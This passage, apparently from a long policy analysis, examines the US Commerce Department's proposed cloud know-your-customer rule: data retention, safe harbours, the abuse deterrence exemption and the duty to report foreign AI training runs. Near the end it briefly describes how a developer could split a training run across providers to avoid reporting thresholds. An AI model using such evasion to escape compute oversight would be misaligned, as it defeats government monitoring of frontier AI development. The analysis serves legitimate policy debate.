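BSA wanted providers to keep customer data for no more than 90 days. It argued that large stores of personal data attract thieves, and that NIST guidance advises organisations to keep only the data they need for as long as they need it. It added that a longer period could cause friction with allies whose privacy laws follow the same principle. CDT objected that the rule would apply to every foreign customer regardless of the risk of abuse, and that providers' records could become a target for the kind of attack Commerce hoped to prevent. It proposed collecting less data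 and keeping it for a shorter period, but did not say how long.

Under either proposal, a provider would keep the data for as long as the customer used the account. The proposals differ on how long the provider would keep it after the customer left, which matters because attackers abandon servers quickly. If an attacker used a server in January and then closed the account, the records would be gone by May under BSA's 90-day limit, and a victim who discovered the break-in that summer would find none. Neither Commerce nor BSA offered figures on how long after an attack investigators usually ask for such records, so it's hard to defend either number, but ninety days looks short for crimes that victims may not notice at once.

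The type of record may matter as much as how long providers keep it. A description of a passport is less useful to a thief than a scan of it, and § 7.302 allowed providers to keep either. CDT's idea of a smaller set of data could build on that option by having providers keep the name and payment details for two years and delete any scans much sooner.

### Would safe harbours have helped?

The i2Coalition's main complaint about the program was that Commerce listed factors for a provider to consider but gave no method for weighing them. A provider could not tell whether anything short of checking documents for every potential customer would be enough. It might not learn that Commerce disagreed with its choices until it was too late to change them. Slack, Duffy and colleagues noted in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that fines under IEEPA can be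 substantial for multiple or continuing violations.

The complaint is largely right, but the greater danger was probably that Commerce would later judge a provider's whole procedure too weak, since one weak procedure could affect thousands of accounts. An honest mistake about one customer was probably less dangerous. A reasonable belief can be wrong, and the examples Commerce gave in the preamble of violations of the identification rules were failures to create or certify a program.

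The i2Coalition expected this uncertainty to make responsible companies too strict, but it could also have made others too lenient. When each company interprets the standard for itself, the most lenient will attract customers that the others turn away, and these may include attackers.

The i2Coalition proposed safe harbours for checks on foreign customers outside the mass market, to give providers more certainty. A provider could accept an individual's own statement of identity unless it had specific reasons to doubt the statement. For a company, the provider would meet its duty to obtain ownership information by asking for it at least twice around sign-up, including by email, and again each year. To qualify for the safe harbours, a provider would need a policy or contract terms that allowed it to suspend customers it had reason to believe were acting illegally.

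These terms would have reduced verification to little more than completing a form. In the Norvane example, the provider would not have had to learn who owned 30 percent of the company once two emails had gone unanswered. The i2Coalition cited a precedent in television regulation, where distributors may rely on programme makers' certificates about captions. But a distributor normally knows which company signed the certificate, whereas a cloud provider would be relying on an unknown customer's own statement to establish who that customer was.

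Two other suggestions were more promising. The i2Coalition asked for criteria that would tie a service's risk level to factors such as its computing power and the likelihood of malicious use. Voci wanted Commerce to scrap the program or, failing that, to set tiers based on a provider's size, complexity, products and risk profile. Commerce could, for instance, have specified what check was enough for a single small server paid for with a traceable card, and required a stricter one for a large cluster. Providers would still have had to judge cases that fitted neither description.

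Published tiers would have needed regular revision and would have let some attackers stay just below a threshold. But they would also have let a small provider without a compliance department know, before it opened an account, that it had done enough to verify the customer's identity.

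## Could a provider watch for abuse instead of checking identities?

The only alternative to a customer identification program was an exemption under § 7.306. To seek one, a provider would set up an abuse deterrence program, a set of procedures for detecting misuse of its servers and acting on it, and apply to the Secretary of Commerce. An exempt provider would look mainly at what its customers did and much less at who they were. Providers without an exemption would still need an identification program.

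### The program a provider would design

An abuse deterrence program centres on red flags. The Bureau of Industry and Security defined a red flag as a "pattern, practice, or specific activity" that indicates possible malicious cyber activity, and let each provider identify the ones relevant to its business. The provider would consider the accounts it offers, how customers open and use them, and the abuse it has suffered. Commerce gave three categories as examples: suspicious identity information, unusual account activity, and warnings from customers, victims or the police.

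The provider would then have to detect its red flags and "respond appropriately". Commerce listed possible responses, from monitoring the account or contacting the customer to refusing an application, closing an account or notifying law enforcement. The list also includes deciding that "no response or a different response" is warranted. The provider would also have to update the program regularly, train staff as necessary and oversee its resellers. Its board or a senior manager would have to approve the program.

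Commerce introduced most of these lists with "such as" or "may include", so two providers could watch for different things and both follow the rule. Letting a provider do nothing is sensible, since many alarms are false. But § 7.306 does not require the provider to record why it did nothing, so a later reviewer could not easily tell a considered decision from neglect.

Norvane, the invented foreign company whose part-owner had no identity documents, could probably open an account with an exempt provider on the first day. Suppose its ten servers then begin probing thousands of outside machines for weaknesses. The provider treats this as a red flag and asks for an explanation, and Norvane replies that it tests security for paying clients. The provider could ask for proof of the clients' permission, limit outgoing traffic, close the account or accept the answer. Section 7.306 requires the response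 to be appropriate but gives no other guidance on which to choose.

### What Commerce would decide

Commerce would decide whether the whole program was good enough. The provider would send in a written description, and the Secretary could ask for more information. Before making a finding, the Secretary would consult the heads of the Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments, as well as the Director of National Intelligence. The finding would rest on five factors:

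1. whether the program's size and complexity suit the provider's products;
2. whether its ability to deter, detect and respond to red flags is "sufficiently robust";
3. whether the provider oversees its resellers effectively;
4. how far the provider cooperates with law enforcement by supplying forensic information about identified malicious activity;
5. whether the provider takes part in public-private collaboration, in particular a consortium for sharing data.

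Commerce did not say how much weight each factor would carry. The Secretary "may" grant an exemption, so even a provider that did well on all five factors would have no right to one. The Secretary would also have to find that the provider follows "security best practices", but Commerce had not settled what those were. In the preamble, it asked commenters whether suitable practices existed and suggested better logging of system and network events as one possibility.

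It is unclear whether the second factor covers only the red flags a provider has chosen. If it does, a provider could pass by choosing a few that are easy to detect. But the definition of a red flag isn't limited to those a provider chooses, so Commerce could probably count missing red flags against a provider. The provider might not learn which ones mattered until it received the decision on its application.

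### A consortium that did not yet exist

The fifth factor depended on a consortium that Commerce described but did not set up. Its members would develop "privacy-preserving data sharing and analytics", which means analysing data without linking it to particular people more than the task requires. Sharing data could help a provider recognise an attacker who has moved on from another company. SIIA similarly argued for closer partnership because a single company or agency rarely has all the relevant data.

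However, recognising the same attacker at two companies means linking two accounts, and privacy-preserving methods are supposed to limit such links. Commerce proposed that providers try solutions in a test environment run by industry or the government.

The text is also unclear about whether only consortium members would have duties. Participation is just "one factor" in granting an exemption, yet providers "must document" how they use the consortium's intelligence. Under § 7.306(c), the consortium "will make available tools and expertise" to smaller providers, but the section does not specify who would found it, pay for it or admit members. If the large providers ran it, they could influence whether a small competitor qualified for an exemption.

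The Institute for Security and Technology, in *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Regulation* (2024), was more hopeful. The think tank was studying how to set up abuse deterrence programs with the Cyber Threat Alliance. It thought that providers in allied countries might voluntarily join a useful consortium, which would extend the consortium's reach to foreign companies that the rule could not regulate. But Voci pointed out that sharing threat information can expose a company to liability and raise privacy problems, which may deter small providers in particular.

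### Would cooperation with the police be voluntary?

Section 7.306(d) describes the fourth factor as "voluntary cooperation with law enforcement", but the list of factors for the Secretary to evaluate omits the word "voluntary" and makes the test the "extent of cooperation".

A provider could refuse an investigator's informal request without breaking the rule, but the refusal could count against its application for the exemption, or later against keeping it. A provider with an ordinary identification program would not face that pressure under § 7.306. It would have no exemption to lose, so it could insist on legal process every time.

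The strength of the pressure would depend partly on what "forensic information" means. It might mean technical traces of an attack, such as a malicious file, or the contents of a customer's server. Commerce limited cooperation to what other laws allow. One of these, as SIIA explained in its objection to the AI reports, is the Stored Communications Act, which bars providers from disclosing customers' communications or records without legal process unless an exception applies. The factor could therefore favour providers that interpret the exceptions broadly.

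Commerce had reason to value cooperation because an exempt provider might hold no verified identities, and forensic help would partly make up for the missing records. But cooperation is barely voluntary when it earns a regulatory benefit. Commerce could instead have judged providers on how quickly they preserve evidence and answer lawful demands. That would have helped investigators without rewarding companies for giving up more than the law requires.

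### Which duties would an exemption lift?

Commerce described the effect of an exemption in four places, and the descriptions differ. The relevant duties are running an identification program (§ 7.302), supervising foreign resellers (§ 7.303), reporting to Commerce about identification programs (§ 7.304) and undergoing government compliance assessments (§ 7.305).

| Passage | Lifted for the provider itself | Lifted for a particular foreign reseller |
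|---|---|---|
| § 7.306(a) | The whole subpart except §§ 7.308 and 7.309 | The same |
| § 7.306(b) | §§ 7.302 and 7.304 | §§ 7.303 and 7.304 |
| § 7.306(e) | §§ 7.302, 7.304 and 7.305 | §§ 7.303 and 7.304 |
| Preamble | §§ 7.302 through 7.305 | The same |

One could read paragraph (a) as the outer limit of the Secretary's power and the later paragraphs as defining the exemption a provider gets for having an abuse deterrence program. Paragraphs (b) and (e) would still conflict, because both describe the effect of the same finding. Under (b), Commerce could still assess an exempt provider under § 7.305, but under (e) it could not, and would have to rely on the provider's annual notices and the threat of revocation. BSA described the exemption as covering §§ 7.303 and 7.304, the pair that applies to resellers.

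Special measures, the orders barring or restricting foreign customers, raise a similar problem. The broad exemption in (a) covers them, but the narrower ones in (b) and (e) do not. Paragraph (g) lets Commerce revoke an exemption "to impose special measures", which makes most sense if an exempt provider would otherwise not be subject to them.

Paragraph (a) also allows exemptions for a "specific type of Account or lessee", and the preamble describes providers applying for them. But the application procedure in (e) mentions only a provider or one of its foreign resellers. A company that wanted to exempt a single low-risk product, such as a very small server, would have had no clear way to apply.

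The i2Coalition wanted a provider's exemption to extend to everyone who resold its products. This has some logic, because the provider's program must already cover its foreign resellers' accounts. But the provider may see only the reseller's account and not the reseller's customers, and an automatic exemption would leave the reseller with no duty to identify them.

No version lifts the duty to report AI training runs under § 7.308, as CCIA (2024) noted. An exempt provider would therefore still need a way to recognise a foreign customer training a reportable model.

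### Would there be time to apply?

Commerce expected providers to comply within a year of a final rule but set no deadline for deciding on exemptions. A provider could spend most of that year building an abuse deterrence program and finish it with neither an exemption nor an identification program.

The US-China Business Council, in *USCBC Comments on Bureau of Industry and Security*, found it unclear whether a company could start with an abuse deterrence program or had to build an identification program first and apply for an exemption later. Nothing in § 7.306 requires the identification program first, so an existing provider could presumably apply during the transition year. But under § 7.304(d), a new provider had to notify Commerce that its identification program was in place before giving any foreign customer an account.

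The Institute for Security and Technology proposed stopping the one-year clock while a provider made a good-faith effort to establish an abuse deterrence program. If the effort failed, the year would begin then. BSA asked Commerce to set a deadline for its decision and to exempt providers while their requests were pending. Voci wanted providers to have no duty to build an identification program until any appeal was over, and at least two years to build one after a decision.

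Some pause is fair, because building both programs would waste money that a small provider could spend on security. But an open-ended pause would let a company with a poor program avoid both sets of duties for as long as Commerce took to reject it. BSA's deadline would limit that risk. Voci's version would leave a rejected applicant without identity checks throughout the review and the appeal, and possibly for another two years.

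Commerce might have struggled to meet a deadline. It estimated that the rule could affect between 25 and 1,837 companies, and according to the i2Coalition, it expected to need only two full-time employees to monitor compliance. It would also have to consult four other senior officials on each exemption.

### What would a good program contain?

The Institute for Security and Technology urged Commerce to specify the minimum elements of an acceptable abuse-monitoring program, since providers that doubted theirs would be accepted might build an identification program instead. CCIA made the same prediction. The i2Coalition asked for examples of red flags, effective reseller arrangements and collaborations that would count.

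BSA went further and proposed a "self-serve exemption". A provider that met listed standards, such as International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cybersecurity certifications, would qualify without applying, and Commerce could check later. This would save time, but it would shift much of the judgment to the bodies that write the standards and the auditors who certify companies. The standards might also miss customer abuse, since a company can protect its own systems well and still rent servers to people who attack others. Commerce would have needed standards that specifically covered such abuse.

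Voci suggested drawing on technologies that federal agencies must use, including log management and tools that detect intrusions on individual machines. Logs can help trace a customer's misuse, but many of the other technologies are better suited to defending a company's own network.

The Center for AI Policy, which favoured more enforcement, raised a different objection in its *Comment on the Commerce Department's Proposed Cloud Computing Rules* (2024). It said Commerce would look closely at written policies but do little to check whether providers followed them. It proposed that each provider submit a small random sample of cases every year, showing how it had applied its program to real customers. This would take little work and would be especially useful for reviewing decisions to do nothing about a red flag. The sample would have to be drawn from all alerts, because a provider that chose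 its own examples would naturally pick the ones it had handled well.

### Losing an exemption

Commerce could revoke an exemption "at any time". The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that the provider would immediately be in breach because it had no identification program. CCIA objected that the proposal included no notice, appeal or grace period.

The commenters asked for similar protections. BSA wanted documentation of the decision and a chance to appeal or fix the problem. Voci wanted written reasons based on evidence, and a chance for the provider to improve its program before having to build an identification program.

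Their case is strong, because Commerce had already offered something similar to providers without an exemption. Under § 7.305(a), if a provider's identification program fell short, Commerce would tell it the specific shortcomings and allow a reasonable time to fix them. A provider that had won approval for its abuse deterrence program would have had less protection than one that had never sought approval. Commerce may have wanted to act quickly when attackers began to rely on an exempt provider, but it could have kept an emergency power for those cases and given notice in all others.

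### Abuse deterrence first?

Many industry groups wanted the exception to become the main rule. In the *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), eleven associations asked Commerce to put more emphasis on abuse deterrence, and wrote that many of their members already analysed risky behaviour and acted to stop it. The eleven included CCIA, SIIA, the i2Coalition and the US Chamber of Commerce, which also commented separately, so the letter and those comments partly represent the same groups. The groups relied on a presidential advisory committee that doubted identity checks would reduce abuse.

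The groups differed on how much Commerce should require of providers. SIIA wanted Commerce to develop best practices with industry and then require them. The Institute for Security and Technology recommended reversing the presumption so that abuse deterrence would come first. The i2Coalition asked Commerce to delay the rule until it had identified effective practices, and then to use regulatory incentives only if providers still needed them.

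The i2Coalition also argued that an abuse deterrence program could be more burdensome than the identification program it replaced, because Commerce listed suspicious identity information as a red flag and so seemed to assume that providers would collect it anyway. This argument overstates the burden, since Commerce gave that red flag only as an example and providers could find warning signs in the payment details they already hold. The request to wait has more merit, because Commerce was inviting applications before it knew what a good program looked like. But waiting would also have removed the threat of identity checks, which gave reluctant providers a reason to improve.

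The three largest American cloud companies also appear to have preferred acting against abuse to checking identities, though their reported statements do not address § 7.306 directly. Amazon Web Services (AWS) argued that the rule would divert resources from effective efforts against malicious activity (Friedman 2024, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*). Microsoft asked Commerce to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" (Friedman 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*). Microsoft and Google Cloud had also objected to the identity provisions of Trump's order because, they said, their existing measures against abuse already met the government's aims (Inside Cybersecurity, *Cloud service providers argue for ‘risk-based approach’ to prevent abuse*).

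These positions fit an exemption based on abuse deterrence, but a company that wanted no new duties would also argue for them. BSA, an association that includes Microsoft, explicitly welcomed the exemption, but this is only indirect evidence of Microsoft's view.

### Judging behaviour instead of identity

Whether a customer is the person named on the application is a question of fact, even if the provider cannot settle it. Judging whether behaviour is malicious often depends on what the customer intends and has permission to do, as in Norvane's case. A provider that watches for abuse therefore needs staff who understand attacks, while one that checks identities needs staff who understand documents and company ownership.

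Watching how customers behave avoids much of the sorting by nationality that made the identification program awkward. Voci wrote that companies already use abuse deterrence techniques against both American and foreign abusers. An attacker who passed as American at sign-up could still set off an alarm by attacking other machines.

The drawback is that, apart from clues at sign-up, a provider can judge behaviour only once the customer has started using the server, whereas it can check a name before handing the server over. Tight limits on new accounts would help, as they would with unverified customers.

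Providers may also see less of what customers do than the case for abuse deterrence suggests. The US-China Business Council wrote that privacy and security concerns generally prevent providers from seeing into customers' workloads. Its members and their allies used this point to argue against the AI reports, while recommending behaviour-based detection for cyberattacks. The two positions are compatible if detection relies on outward signs such as traffic, complaints and payment patterns. CCIA mentioned "blackbox monitoring", which means observing a system only from the outside.

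Outward signs can reveal a server that is scanning or flooding other machines. They are much less useful for detecting a server that stores stolen files, because it may look like an ordinary backup. An exempt provider might then have no alert to act on and no verified name to give investigators.

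## Who was to decide that an AI training run must be reported?

Training an AI model produces few of the outward signs that help a provider spot an attack. The customer's machines run under heavy load for weeks or months, but they don't scan anyone's network, and nobody outside complains. Section 7.308 would still have required every provider to tell Commerce when the provider had "knowledge" that a foreign person was or might be training a model that could help with cyberattacks.

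The reporting duty depended on three judgments: which models are dangerous, whether a particular customer is training one, and what should happen next. Researchers at CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, had listed much the same decisions in an earlier comment on Commerce's chip export rules, and had treated them all as matters for the Bureau of Industry and Security. Under the proposal, Commerce would define which models are dangerous and decide how to respond to a report. Providers would have to work out what their customers were doing, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini also read the text this way.

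### Which models counted as dangerous?

Section 7.301 defines a reportable model in two sentences. Under the first, a model must have the technical profile of a "dual-use foundation model" or have "technical parameters of concern", and someone must also be able to use it to aid or automate part of a cyberattack. The Bureau of Industry and Security's examples include finding software vulnerabilities, choosing targets, tricking people into revealing passwords, controlling hacked machines remotely and generating disinformation.

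Biden's AI order defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. The model must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. A model that meets these conditions is still covered if it has safeguards against misuse.

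Commerce did not define "technical parameters of concern". BSA called the phrase imprecise and said Commerce had not shown that the number of parameters was a good measure of risk.

The capability test would exclude hardly any large models. CDT pointed out that models which write code can already help people find and exploit vulnerabilities, and that almost any generative model can produce disinformation. Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), two CSET researchers who supported the identity checks, also concluded that the definition would cover most of the latest language models, because most can write code. The i2Coalition argued that any AI model could qualify, even one that only generated telephone numbers to dial, but such a simple model would probably not meet the definition's technical profile.

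The reference to disinformation is also hard to reconcile with another definition in the same section. Commerce defined malicious cyber-enabled activity as an attempt to compromise computers, networks or the information on them. Spreading a false news story does not meet this definition unless an attacker uses the story as bait, for example in an email with a harmful link.

Commerce said in the second sentence of the definition that a model "shall be considered" reportable if it met technical conditions that Commerce would publish later. The literal wording would make any model that met the conditions reportable, but a model that did not meet them could still qualify under the first sentence. In the preamble, however, Commerce called the future conditions a "binding interpretation" of the definition, which seems to mean that only models meeting them would be reportable. It also suggested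 that they might include a limit on the computation used in pre-training, the long first stage of a model's training. If the conditions were exhaustive, a provider could have ignored the list of capabilities and checked only the conditions.

No such conditions existed when Commerce asked for comments. Biden's order had set an interim threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but Commerce left it out of the proposed regulation. The threshold therefore depended on the order, which Biden's successor later rescinded.

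### Could Commerce set the conditions without asking for comments?

Commerce planned to publish the technical conditions as "interpretive rules", which explain what an existing rule means. The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires an agency to invite public comment before it adopts a rule with the force of law, but does not require this for interpretive rules.

The i2Coalition argued that the conditions would determine which transactions a provider had to report, under threat of penalties, rather than just explain the rule, and that nobody could derive them from words as vague as "technical parameters of concern". One closely relevant case it cited was *Hoctor v. Department of Agriculture* (1996). The department had required owners of dangerous animals to build fences eight feet high, and defended this as an interpretation of a regulation that called for sound enclosures. A federal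 appeals court disagreed, because nobody could derive the eight-foot figure from the regulation.

A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations has the same problem, and Commerce weakened its position by describing the conditions as binding. It might have relied instead on a separate exemption for rules that involve foreign affairs, but that would have required a different justification. It also had a practical reason to move fast, since AI changes quickly and Biden had told it to update the conditions as necessary. Commerce invited comments on the definition and on the process for setting conditions, but gave commenters no figure to assess. It could have proposed a first threshold, let companies test it against their own business, and then argued over how to revise it.

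### What did a provider have to know?

The duty to report arose from a "covered transaction". This meant a deal that a foreign person made, or that someone else made for that person or on their behalf, if the deal led to the training of a reportable model or "could result" in it. Both proposed and completed deals counted. A deal that was not covered at first became covered if later changes meant that it could lead to such training.

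A provider had to report only if it had "knowledge" of the transaction. Commerce took this definition from its export control regulations, where "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. An official can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them. A provider that suspected a customer and told its sales staff not to ask questions would therefore have had "knowledge", but a provider with no reason for suspicion would not.

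This standard is fairly hard for the government to meet, but the phrase "could result" weakens it considerably. Suppose Norvane, the invented foreign company from earlier examples, returns to rent 10,000 AI chips for ten months and describes its project only as "research". The provider may not know whether Norvane will train a model or run an existing one for its own customers, but it knows that a cluster of this size *could* train a large model. On a literal reading, the provider must report the order because of its size, though a narrower reading would require some evidence of what Norvane intends to do.

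Commerce also wrote, in the preamble's discussion of penalties, that a provider would commit a violation if it failed to report a transaction that it "knows or should know" about. "Should know" usually covers careless ignorance, which the export control definition does not clearly cover. The i2Coalition complained that the rule assumed providers could monitor the software on their servers. That complaint overstates § 7.308, under which a provider without evidence would have had nothing to report, but it is a reasonable worry under the preamble, because an official could ask afterwards why the provider had not looked.

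### The four examples

Commerce included four examples in § 7.308, and treated all of them as covered transactions:

- A foreign company signs an agreement to train a model on a provider's machines, and the model's specifications meet the technical conditions.
- An American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in credits for computing time. It has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train a reportable model.
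- An American company agrees to train a model for a foreign company. The model is not reportable at first, but changes to the training, or new insight into what the model can do, give the American company reason to believe that it will be.
- An American company trains a reportable model for a foreign company on machines housed in a third company's building. The company that does the training must report it.

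In every example, the American company knows what the computing power is for, or has good reason to believe it does, because it has seen the specifications, has learned of its partner's plans or is doing the training itself. The second example supports the narrower reading of "could result" because it depends on what the foreign company "intends" to do with its credits. None of the examples covers a customer like Norvane, which rents a large cluster without explaining why. Commerce also gave no example of a transaction that a provider need not report, which would have been more useful than a fourth example of one that it must report.

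The last two examples also stretch the rule's coverage. A company that trains a model for a client is selling a finished product or a professional service. The client may never run software it chose on the company's machines, so it is doubtful that the company is offering IaaS.

If a foreign developer hired an American contractor to rent the chips and train a model, the cloud provider would apparently have no duty to report it, even if the provider knew about the foreign client. The phrase "on behalf of a foreign person" suggests that the provider must report such a customer, but the exemption for American accounts in § 7.302(d) also covers § 7.308. The contractor might have to report instead, if it counted as a provider.

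Commerce defined "training" as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. This includes fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts an existing model with a small amount of extra training. If the technical conditions depended on the computation used in pre-training, as the preamble suggested, a customer who fine-tuned a very large model for a few hours could trigger a report, even though the provider would see only a small job on a few chips.

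### Deadlines that did not quite fit together

A provider had to file its report within 15 calendar days of a covered transaction "occurring" or of having knowledge that one had occurred. Section 7.308 does not specify which date applies, but the later one makes more sense, since the duty to report does not exist before the provider knows of the transaction.

Foreign resellers had 15 days to report to the American provider, which had to file with Commerce within 30 days "of the covered transaction". For this filing deadline, the text mentions only the transaction, not when anyone learned of it. If a reseller discovered after 40 days that a customer had been training a reportable model from the start, and told the provider that same day, the provider would already be ten days late. Providers also had 15 days to answer Commerce's follow-up questions, and 15 days to correct a report after learning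 that it was wrong.

### What the report had to contain

According to the preamble, a report would identify the customer and disclose the existence of the training run. Commerce asked commenters what else, if anything, it should require, although the text of the proposed regulation already required much more.

| Information | In the preamble's list? | Where a provider could get it |
|---|---|---|
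| Name, address, payment details, email and telephone number | Yes | Sign-up and billing records |
| IP addresses used for access | Yes, though § 7.308 adds the date and time of each access | Its own logs |
| Existence of the training run | Yes | The customer, or inference |
| Ultimate beneficial owner | No | Mostly the customer |
| Estimated number of operations | No | An estimate from chip use |
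| Expected start and completion dates | No | The rental contract, in part |
| Training practices, including the type of chip | No | Its own inventory for the chip, the customer for the rest |
| Policies for protecting model weights | No | The customer |
| Serious security incidents over the past four years | No | The customer |

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without paying for its training, so the government had good reason to ask how well a developer guards them. But § 7.308 does not specify whose security practices and incidents the report should describe. Commenters generally assumed that Commerce meant the customer's, although the provider's security also matters when the weights are on its machines. The item on chips is garbled. It requires "the model of the primary AI used in the training run accelerators",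 by which Commerce presumably meant the model of the chip.

BSA objected that providers generally cannot see their customers' security practices, and that contracts and some local laws restrict providers from looking. The US-China Business Council thought it extremely unlikely that customers would give a provider confidential details about their models to pass to the American government.

The knowledge standard does not resolve this objection. It protects a provider that never finds out about a training run, but a provider that does find out must respond to every item on the list and certify that the report is "true, correct, and complete". Section 7.309 prohibits false or misleading statements. Perhaps a provider could have written "unknown" beside the questions on weight security, but Commerce did not confirm that it would accept this. Commerce could easily have limited the certificate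 to the provider's own records and had the customer vouch for the rest.

### Could a report stop a training run?

Section 7.308 requires no waiting period or approval. A provider could sign a contract, start the run, report it two weeks later and go on serving the customer. Commerce could ask for more information about activities or risks that raised national security concerns, but the section gives it no power to halt the training. The only suspension it provides for applies to foreign resellers that do not comply with the reporting rules, regardless of how dangerous the model is.

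Section 7.309 prohibits a provider from serving a foreign person in breach of a "direction, determination, or condition", but under that wording Commerce needs some other basis for issuing the direction. The closest basis in the proposal is a special measure, which requires evidence of malicious cyber activity by the foreign person or by people in its country. Training a model that someone could misuse is not in itself malicious cyber activity, so a report alone would not have justified a special measure. A report could have prompted an investigation, and Commerce kept whatever powers it had under other laws, such as export controls.

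Commerce therefore kept the decision about what should follow a report, but under this rule it could do little then except ask more questions. This limit makes the reporting duty easier to defend, because a provider's mistaken report would not by itself have cut off a customer's computing power, but it also makes the duty less useful, particularly when a training run is short.

### What 10<sup>26</sup> operations look like on a bill

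BSA asked Commerce to replace the definition with one based on computation, and suggested the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in Biden's order.

Suppose that each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, about 40 percent of the theoretical peak of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when Commerce wrote the proposal. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take one chip 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> seconds, or about 69 million hours. It would take a cluster of 10,000 chips 289 days and a cluster of 100,000 chips 29 days. If the provider took all of its 15 days to report, the run on the larger cluster would be half over before Commerce received the report.

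A provider could hardly overlook an order of this size. Even at one dollar per chip-hour, it would cost $69 million. Norvane's 10,000 chips would pass the threshold in ten months if Norvane used them for a single run nearly all of that time.

The provider knows how many chips it has rented out, what type they are, how long they were rented and how it has connected them. The Consumer Technology Association (2024), which represents technology companies, told Commerce that the amount of computing capacity and the type of infrastructure were the only technical criteria that a provider could see. A provider can't work out the number of operations from a bill alone, because that number also depends on how fully the customer's software uses the chips. If Norvane's software used the chips at 20 percent of their peak instead of 40 percent, the same 69 million chip-hours would yield half as many operations.

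Developers run experiments, discard failed attempts and start again, so their total computing use may be two to four times what the final training run requires. A customer that had used enough computing power for 10<sup>26</sup> operations might therefore have trained a model with a quarter to half of that amount. Or it might have trained no model at all, because running a popular model for millions of users also takes large clusters.

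BSA took its figure of 10<sup>26</sup> operations from Biden's order, but its threshold was in one respect stricter. The order's interim test also required a single cluster capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, which would take about 100,000 chips like the H100. BSA mentioned only the total number of operations. Norvane's cluster has a tenth of the required capacity, so its ten-month run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have met BSA's threshold but not the order's.

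### The case for asking providers

The fullest argument for using cloud companies as a source of information about AI development appeared in the month Biden signed his order. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that companies renting out AI chips should identify any customer whose computing use approached a set threshold. From the customer's identity and chip use, the government could learn who was working at the leading edge of AI without reading anyone's code or data.

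Egan and Heim based their argument on how the industry sells computing power. Providers charge by the chip-hour and can estimate the number of operations from those hours. Customers that need thousands of chips usually have to request them in advance and negotiate with a sales team. Egan and Heim also expected few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less computing power than a leading AI developer or about as much. For the exceptions, they suggested warnings when a customer reached 50 and 80 percent of the threshold.

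Egan and Heim recognised that providers cannot easily verify what a customer does with the chips. Providers protect their customers' privacy, and some offer "confidential computing", which technically prevents them from seeing the data. The two suggested starting with evidence that providers can see without inspecting the data, such as how the customer wants its chips connected. They hoped that network traffic patterns might one day help to distinguish training a model from everyday use of one.

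Commerce adopted the general idea but changed several important parts:

- Egan and Heim's scheme used a total number of operations as the trigger, while Commerce relied on a description of capabilities and left the conditions for later.
- In their scheme, the government would define "high-risk" profiles and providers would report the customers that matched them. Commerce wanted a report on every foreign customer that trained a reportable model.
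- They wanted the government to be able to order a provider to pause or stop service to a customer that broke the rules. Section 7.308 has no equivalent for an individual customer.

Their version would have required less guesswork from providers about the model, but not about the customer. Some of the high-risk factors they suggested are simple, such as whether a customer is on a government sanctions list. Others, such as whether its directors have "significant ties" to a country of concern, would have required as much judgment as anything in Commerce's proposal.

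Several critics of § 7.308 accepted part of this argument. BSA thought know-your-customer rules could play an important role if they focused on the most capable models. Feldgoise and Dohmen called a threshold based on computation imperfect but probably the best option. The Consumer Technology Association considered computing capacity a rough guide to a model's abilities and a poor guide to its risks, but conceded that nobody yet had a better benchmark.

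### Splitting a run to stay below the threshold

People can avoid a published reporting threshold by staying just under it. American banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and customers split up their deposits to avoid this until Congress made that a crime. Egan and Heim expected AI developers to try the same. Feldgoise and Dohmen warned that a developer could divide its training among several data centres or even several providers.

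If Norvane divided its run equally among ten providers, each would see about 7 million chip-hours and none would have reason to report. This would be awkward for Norvane, because training works best when the chips are in one place with fast connections between them. To deal with evasion, Commerce defined "transaction" to include arrangements designed to circumvent the rule. That would make the scheme unlawful but would not help the ten providers discover it.

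To find such customers, providers would have to compare records, which could raise problems under competition law. Egan and Heim proposed government guidance and cryptographic methods that let two companies identify the customers they share without revealing the others. The proposed consortium on abuse deterrence might have been a suitable place to try this, but Commerce did not connect it to the AI reports.

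### Why not have the customers report?

The most serious legal objection was that the reports would violate the Stored Communications Act, which limits the disclosure of customers' records. CDT argued that the law covers most IaaS providers because it applies to anyone who offers storage or processing to the public. The government would need at least a subpoena for a customer's name and payment details, and possibly a court order for its access logs. Section 7.308 required providers to hand over all of these routinely. CDT added that IEEPA's general powers could not override a more specific statute. The Consumer Technology Association also suspected that logging IP addresses for the government would be surveillance that needs a separate court order.

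These objections are strong, and Commerce did not address the act in its explanation of the reports. The act allows disclosure with the customer's consent, so a provider might have written that consent into its contracts for large clusters. But Commerce did not propose this, and BSA and CDT both thought the existing exceptions did not cover the reports. CDT recommended dropping the reports or limiting them to companies outside the act.

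To avoid this problem, BSA suggested that foreign customers notify the American government themselves when they used more than a set amount of computing power. The provider would only check that they had done so. This would remove the conflict over disclosure and direct the questions to the only party that knows the answers.

A malicious customer could lie in its notification, but it could also lie to a provider that was filling in a report, so BSA's version is little worse in this respect. It also gives the provider a check that does not depend on trusting the customer, because the provider knows how many chips it has rented out and could refuse to supply a large cluster until the customer produced proof of its notification. If Norvane described its training run as weather forecasting, the government would at least have Norvane's name, the size of its cluster and a false statement to investigate.

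The i2Coalition's alternative was much weaker. It would have let providers rely on a customer's own certificate that its model did not meet the technical conditions. A dishonest customer would sign anyway, and the government would hear nothing, even about a cluster of 100,000 chips. The alternative would work better if the certificate protected a provider only below a certain amount of computing power, or only as long as the provider had no evidence that the certificate was false.

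### Which foreigners, and whose allies?

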